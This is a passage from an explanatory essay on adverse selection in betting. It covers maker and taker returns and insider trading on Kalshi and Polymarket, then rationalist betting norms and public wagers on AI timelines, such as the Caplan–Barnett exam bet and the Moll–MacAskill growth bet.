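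Bartlett and O'Hara found little sign of this overpayment in single-name markets in 2023 and 2024, but it grew as trading expanded through 2025. The risk of selling only Yes may explain why sellers haven't driven the price down. Makers who did so would have earned $9.91 million, more than twice what makers earned by trading both sides. But their results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and every market in their worst fifth settled at Yes. They would have had nothing to offset their losses when informed buyers knew the event would happen.

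Makers get some warning of informed trading. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into $500 blocks, kept those with prices between 30 and 70 cents, and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been. In single-name markets, makers earned an average of $41 on a block after the most balanced trading and lost $12 after the most one-sided trading. In broad markets, the imbalance made no difference. A rush to buy Yes on Bitcoin may only reflect the last hour's price, which can reverse before the contract settles. A rush to one side of a question about one person is better evidence that somebody knows the answer.

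### Cheap contracts

Bürgi and colleagues measured percentage returns on 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Makers' average return was −9.64% and takers' was −31.46%, after takers' fees. Both averages can be this negative, even though one side's loss is the other's gain, because they count every contract equally, whatever its price. A 5-cent contract that loses returns −100%, while the 95-cent contract on the other side returns only 5.3%. The averages therefore mostly reflect poor returns on cheap contracts, not the share of their money that makers or takers lost. People who bought at under 10 cents lost over 60% of what they paid, while makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

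Bürgi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people with strong opinions accept the price on offer, while people with milder opinions post an offer and wait for a better one. This difference gives makers an advantage, but it doesn't explain why they also lose on cheap contracts. Explaining those losses requires the further assumption that people slightly overestimate small probabilities, judging a 5% chance to be about 9% on average.

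The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, but the margin of error included zero. When they grouped related contracts by event and gave each event equal weight, buyers gained 4.1 cents per dollar. In the first calculation, buyers who had posted their own offers rather than accepting someone else's also lost money.

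People who post offers on prediction markets generally do better than people who accept them. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that successful traders tended to post offers that turned out well, while unsuccessful traders tended to accept existing offers. A paper by Joshua Della Vedova, summarized in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, suggests that this advantage has little to do with knowing the outcome. Retail traders picked the winner 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and made $133 million.

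An offer on an exchange is therefore much weaker evidence about the outcome than an offer from a stranger who has sought you out. Many makers quote prices to everyone, often on both sides, so r is close to 1 for their offers. A taker's main risk is paying too much. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* estimates that retail takers lost a net $583.5 million on Kalshi between July 2021 and May 2026.

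### How much do insiders win?

A few hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bought Yes shares on a US strike by that date, at prices as low as 10 cents. They made about $1.2 million. One placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, looked for similar bets in over 93,000 Polymarket markets between February 2024 and February 2026. They scored each account's bets in each market on five signs: size relative to other people's bets, size relative to the account's other bets, profit, timing, and concentration on one side. They flagged 210,718 cases, with a win rate of 69.9% and a total anomalous profit of about $143 million. They consider this almost certainly an underestimate, because they left out positions below $500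 and could not detect insiders who kept their bets small. But because profit was one of the signs, the method was bound to find winners. Mitts and Ofir show that luck alone is very unlikely to explain so many, but they accept that they can't see what any trader knew.

Akey and colleagues doubt that inside information explains the biggest winners. They found that the top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of all profits, and that the most successful accounts' trading did not look like insider trading. This is compatible with Mitts and Ofir's total, which averages less than $700 per flagged case. That total is only about 0.6% of the $24.6 billion that buyers paid on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026, by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's count. Insiders could have won the whole total even if the largest profits went to people who post offers all day.

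A third study, by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, separates skilled traders from suspected insiders. The Jerusalem Post reports that they analysed 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3% accounted for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. They also flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and stopped trading after it. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but bet on too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy.

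That is roughly one suspected insider in 900 accounts, but the average is a poor guide to any particular question. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 66,425 longshot bets, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. A bettor who pays 35 cents breaks even by winning 35% of the time. It found that 25% of these bets won across all political markets, but 52% won in markets on military and defence events. Taking the other side of those military bets was, on average, a serious mistake. Some of the winners may have had no inside information themselves, because the same group's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that professional traders and automated accounts seem to copy the likely insiders.

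Prices alone rarely show whether information leaked. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to measure how much of a price's movement happened before the news became public. Of 12,708 markets on subjects where insiders were plausible, only 88 allowed the calculation, and only 12 produced a result that stayed stable when the assumed time of the news shifted slightly. One obstacle was that many contracts depended on vague words such as "strike" or "custody", which made it hard to say exactly when the event had happened.

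### AI companies and the rules on insiders

Many employees of technology companies know about a launch before the public does, so if you bet on a release date, some of the people taking the other side may already know it. Mitts and Ofir report that one Polymarket trader appeared to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's web browser. Another made over $1 million by predicting the results of Google's Year in Search, its annual list of popular searches. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, cites a case in which US prosecutors charged a Google employee with insider trading.

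Other cases concern military secrets. Israeli authorities indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly betting on Polymarket with classified information. In April 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of these markets, brought a case against a US soldier over bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Exchanges also act on their own. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Kalshi has penalized a candidate for betting on his own election and a media company worker for trading on unreleased material. ForkLog, citing Reuters, reports that Kalshi flagged more than 400 suspicious trades in early 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025.

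Kalshi bars anyone with non-public information about a contract's subject from trading on it, which would in principle cover the fraternity members in the Bezos case. Polymarket's US exchange mostly follows the narrower federal approach, which prohibits trading on information obtained or used in breach of a duty. If Bezos's family freely shared its plans, the fraternity members may not have breached any duty. By July 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills, some taking the broader approach and others the narrower one.

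Bartlett and O'Hara take no side on a strict rule, which would protect uninformed traders but also discourage the trades that move prices towards the truth. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called trades based on inside information "sort of an inevitability" with "a lot of benefits", according to Quartz. Even strict enforcement would leave many informed counterparties, because traders can gain an advantage from public information, as the No buyers did in the Netflix market.

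## Rationalist betting and public wagers on AI timelines

The rationalist community, the writers and readers around LessWrong, treats betting on one's beliefs as good practice. Turning down a bet there can look like losing the argument, whereas nobody notices if you ignore an offer on an exchange. The forecasting site Metaculus quotes economist Bryan Caplan's Bettor's Oath, which includes the line "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." Caplan wrote for Econlib (2021) that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about.

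### Bet or update

In one LessWrong discussion of this norm, you lend someone a coin that you know to be fair. He flips it, looks at the result, and offers to stake $90 on heads against your $10 on tails. Under the rule "bet or update", you must either accept or raise your probability of heads to at least 90%. This replaces an older rule that told you to offer both sides of a bet at your own probability, which would let someone who had seen the coin take the winning side.

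The newer rule works for the coin because you lose that bet only if you are wrong about the coin. In bets on more complicated questions, you can lose for other reasons. If you refuse a bet that is worth your time, you must think your chance of collecting is below the break-even probability. But you may think so because you distrust the wording, doubt that the other person will pay, or suspect a trick you haven't found. Those doubts change your mind about the bet, but perhaps hardly at all about the subject.

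People sometimes decline a favorable bet because it isn't worth their time. Before the 2016 US election, a commenter on a blog gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning. Another reader offered him a bet that would pay him $10 if Clinton won and cost him $1,000 if Donald Trump won. He declined because at 99% that bet only roughly breaks even. He also declined to risk $500 against $10, which at 99% would have gained him an average of $4.90. The other reader concluded that he no longer believed his own number, but someone who did believe it could have found better odds on PredictIt, a betting exchange that was also more likely to pay out. His refusal was therefore weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

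### Heicklen's argument for suspicion

Ricki Heicklen, a former professional trader, argues on LessWrong that people should be suspicious of much more than bets. She claims that any trade you get to make is worse than it first looked, because somebody chose to take the other side or everybody else passed it up.

In her main financial example, people expect a company called Widgets to merge. A share will be worth $100 if the merger goes through and nothing if it doesn't. Four in five such mergers have gone through, so you value the share at $80 and offer to buy at $79 and sell at $81. If people traded with you at random, you would make an average of $1 per trade. But someone who buys at $81 presumably has a reason to think the share is worth more. Perhaps he used different records and arrived at 85%. You should move your own estimate to somewhere between 80% and 85%. If you settle on 82.5%,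 you have sold a share worth $82.50 for $81, and your expected profit of $1 has become an expected loss of $1.50. You didn't find out that he disagreed with you until you had traded with him.

Heicklen's other examples include an empty carriage on a crowded subway train, a restaurant with free tables at dinnertime, and the leftovers from Thanksgiving. Critics on LessWrong replied that many of these are not adverse selection as economists use the term, since nobody who leaves you the worst leftovers, for instance, has private information about them. One critic added that in the economists' version, as with Akerlof's used cars, worthwhile trades never happen, while anyone can see that a restaurant is empty and adjust. Another pointed out that most everyday trades, such as buying milk, leave the buyer better off. Heicklen answered that she had claimed only that trades are worse than they seem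 until you ask why they are available to you, not that all trades are bad.

The critics are right about the term, but Heicklen's advice applies better to bets than to buying groceries. You know what a shop gains by selling you milk, but in a bet for money, your counterparty can gain only what you lose, unless he has some other reason to bet.

Other readers objected that too much suspicion would have kept the investor Michael Burry out of one of his best trades. In 2001 he researched Avant!, a software company in legal trouble over stolen code. It held $100 million in cash and generated another $100 million a year, but the stock market valued it at only $250 million. He bought at $12 a share and kept buying as the price fell to $2, and a buyer later took the company over at $22. One reader argued that a professional has to understand adverse selection well enough not to let it frighten him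 out of good trades. The reader who had brought up Burry said he was asking how you know whether you are Burry or the person selling to him at $2. Burry had a good answer because he knew why the sellers were willing to trade. They were reacting to bad publicity, which had little to do with what the company was worth.

### Updating too far

In Rischel's puzzle, Omega profits from people who accept its bets, and Omicron fools those who change their minds after every offer. One reader of the post noticed that declining the bet and keeping your opinion, though odd, is safer than it sounds. If both superintelligences can predict that you will do this, neither has any reason to approach you.

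A person offering a bet risks no more than his stake, so a five-cent offer should hardly change your beliefs. A large stake isn't always a sign of information either. *Should you announce your bets publicly?* describes someone who agreed to buy a bitcoin for $1 million in 90 days, when the price was about $30,000. If he had expected the price to pass $1 million, he could have bought one immediately at the market price. The post argues that he was paying to show commitment to a cause, and that the odds in public bets are therefore a poor guide to what the bettors believe. In another example, an author bet that his book would change a well-known reader's mind, which advertised the book to that reader's audience. The post recommends betting anonymously to remove such motives.

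Bookmakers learn from informed bettors without losing much to them. In a comment on Rischel's post, the writer Gwern explains that bookmakers accept small bets from them and then adjust the odds for everyone else. The bettors resent this, particularly because bookmakers can also close their accounts.

### Defences for the person who gets the offer

The simplest defence is to ask why someone is offering you the bet. When Heicklen looks for parking in New York, she asks drivers who are pulling out of a space why they are leaving. Usually they have somewhere to be, but more than once she has learned that parking there was about to become illegal. The most reassuring reasons for offering a bet are those that would apply equally well if the person offering it were going to lose, such as a love of betting or a wish for publicity. They may lie about their reasons, but you can often check whether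 they bet with everyone.

You can also ask him to quote the odds and let you choose the side. As Morris's work on refusing both sides implied, this fails if he can guess which side you will choose. LessWrong commenters add that he still decides when to ask. If he knows that an event is 90% likely and that you think it is 30% likely, he can quote even odds and you will choose the wrong side. The defence is weak for anyone who has published forecasts, because a counterparty can read them first.

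If the person offering the bet won't quote odds, it helps to settle on a limit before hearing his price. Heicklen warns against offering to buy at whatever price a seller names, because the seller will name a high one. She suggests writing down your limit before asking for the price, so that you don't reveal the limit or change it under pressure.

Small stakes limit what you can lose while learning from a bet. One Econlib reader recalled that as a young teenager he made three or four bets with his brother, completely sure each time that he was right, and lost them all. For less than $10, he learned that he overrated his own knowledge and that when his brother was willing to bet, his brother was probably right.

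*Betting and consent*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, looks at the problem from the side of the person offering the bet. Sempere argues that some people cannot give fully informed consent to his bets, because they wouldn't bet if they knew how much better he was at forecasting, and they may only learn this by losing. He is comfortable betting against fellow forecasters, and he won over €500 from a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory who expected Donald Trump to return to office after losing in 2020. He was less comfortable with a person who showed signs of mania, and cancelled that bet after winning it. In future, he plans to try sending his essay to people in doubtful cases before betting with them, so that they know why he is offering the bet. Some of them will presumably decline.

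### Public evidence and badly chosen questions

In most public wagers on AI, both sides have read the same papers. As another Econlib reader argued, you learn less from someone's willingness to bet when the facts are easy to check than when he may be hiding some of them. The person offering the bet may still have chosen the question well or badly.

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In response, Barnett and Besiroglu offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet up to $1,000 with anyone who agreed. They wrote the terms themselves and listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score above 90% on the MATH set of competition problems, and a robot that could reliably handle the dishes. They would win if no more than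 one of these happened by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour. Two people accepted, one staking $500 against $500 on the earlier date and the other $1,500 against $500 on the later one. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen the question, the side and the odds, but they still knew less than they needed to. Barnett downloaded the MATH problems only after a new model had done surprisingly well on them, and found that many were routine. He later estimated that about 80% required no sophisticated intuition. Another milestone in the bet was a training run that used a vast amount of computing power or cost $1 billion, which the existing trend would have reached within about three and a half years. Barnett was surprised that so few people took the bet, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen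 how poor his predictions were. Like makers on Kalshi, he and Besiroglu could lose to anyone who had done more research.

This offer also shows why "bet or update" should be applied carefully. The 2030 version was worth accepting only for someone at least 75% confident that two of the milestones would happen. The post it answered had given a probability of only a little over 30%, and for a different event, so its supporters could refuse the bet without contradicting themselves. The offer was also a poor guide to Barnett's beliefs. He thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

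Caplan had more control over his bet with Barnett. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, the two worked out the terms that Caplan published in *AI Bet!* An AI had to earn an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid in advance. Caplan wrote the exams, so he probably knew the question as well as any offerer could. He would also grade the answers, although Barnett could appeal to another economist.

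Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan refused to concede because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The deadline is still two years away, but later in 2023 he admitted in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett would probably win. He had relied on a rule that at least 95% of new technologies are overhyped, so his confidence came from a general view about technology, not from special knowledge of what the next model could do.

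Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, bet only their reputations on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. After a debate in late 2021, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, since he had given that result twice the probability. If it didn't, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is not much more than 84%.

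AI systems won gold in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. But the choice of question mattered greatly. Christiano had separately given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, and according to *hurtling through 2026*, the systems that won gold in 2025 all failed on problem 6. The deadline also caused confusion. Christiano explained in comments on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that some of their earlier remarks referred to the end of 2025 and others to the contest that summer. Although he had looked up past problems and medal thresholds before settling on his number, he wrote that neither man had thought carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to update much on the result.

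### When money changes value

Some people accept AI bets because of when they get the money. In 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky's terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan considered it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. He in effect made a loan, and the terms are weak evidence of how likely either man thinks extinction is.

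Nobody else took Caplan's bet for nine years. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn then accepted $250 in return for $500 in 2030, again adjusted for inflation. Doubling the money in under four years means paying more than 18% a year, far above ordinary interest rates, so the bet is expensive for Colbourn unless he values the money much more now or wants to make a point. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar, earlier bet. Its author paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports, and will get back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The author, who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, wanted to raise money for animal welfare, so he looked for someone very worried about AI and thought of Colbourn first. Choosing the counterparty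 for a fixed question, as he did, can be as profitable as choosing the question.

In the largest of these wagers, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others (Moll 2026, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*). MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Moll made the first proposal and MacAskill suggested terms. Moll then added a clause to exclude rebounds from recessions, and MacAskill added one so that only humans count as people. Writing the terms together let each side close a loophole that the other might have used.

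At 4 to 1, the break-even probability for the fast-growth side is 20%, as long as money is worth the same whoever wins. But a dollar may matter less to people who have become much richer. Let v be the value of a dollar after explosive growth, compared with its value otherwise, and p the probability of that growth. The fast-growth side breaks even when

4vp = 1 − p, so p = 1/(1 + 4v)

The side betting on explosive growth needs a 33% chance of winning if a dollar is worth half as much afterward, and a 50% chance if it is worth a quarter as much. In the second case, someone who thought explosive growth was 40% likely should bet against it, because he would collect when he needed the money and pay when he had plenty. *Should you announce your bets publicly?* calls this insurance. One year of 15% growth would not cut the value of a dollar to a quarter, so the effect may be small if growth barely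 passes the threshold.

Adjusting the stakes for inflation doesn't solve this problem, because it preserves what the money buys but doesn't account for how much the winner needs it. Caplan and Barnett tried another solution in their growth bet, which runs to 2043, by setting the stakes at $2,000 and $500 of shares in the S&P 500 index, so the payment will grow with the stock market. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output quadruples or halves from its 2024 level by the end of 2044, and otherwise pays $1,000. These terms are harder to interpret because his winnings could arrive when money matters very little or when he badly needs it.

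Both sides of Moll's bet seem sincere, given the six-figure stakes. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) considers the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. But if the bettors value future money differently, they could agree on these terms while disagreeing about growth much less than the bet suggests.

### Publicity and inside knowledge

In December 2024, Miles Brundage bet the AI sceptic Gary Marcus $20,000 to $2,000 that AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries, and most came from essays in which Marcus had proposed similar bets. At face value, Brundage needed to be 91% sure of winning. But in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they each promised to donate their stake to charity whatever happened, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.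 They wanted to contribute to public debate, and warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Early in the bet, 54 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

Brundage had left OpenAI two months earlier, after six years there. A confident offer from someone in his position deserves more weight than an outsider's, even if he wants publicity, because he may have seen research that others have not. Insiders have the same advantage on prediction markets. A commenter on the Olympiad bet handled this problem well. He said that most deep learning researchers would be on Yudkowsky's side, but added that he had no inside evidence about current projects.

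The exam bet shows how much such evidence can matter. When Caplan and Barnett agreed their terms in January 2023, the public had seen ChatGPT get a D. OpenAI had already had GPT-4, which would soon get an A, since August 2022. Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, and nothing suggests that he knew about GPT-4. If an OpenAI employee had offered Caplan the same bet, the terms would have looked just as fair, but Caplan would have had a very good reason to refuse.
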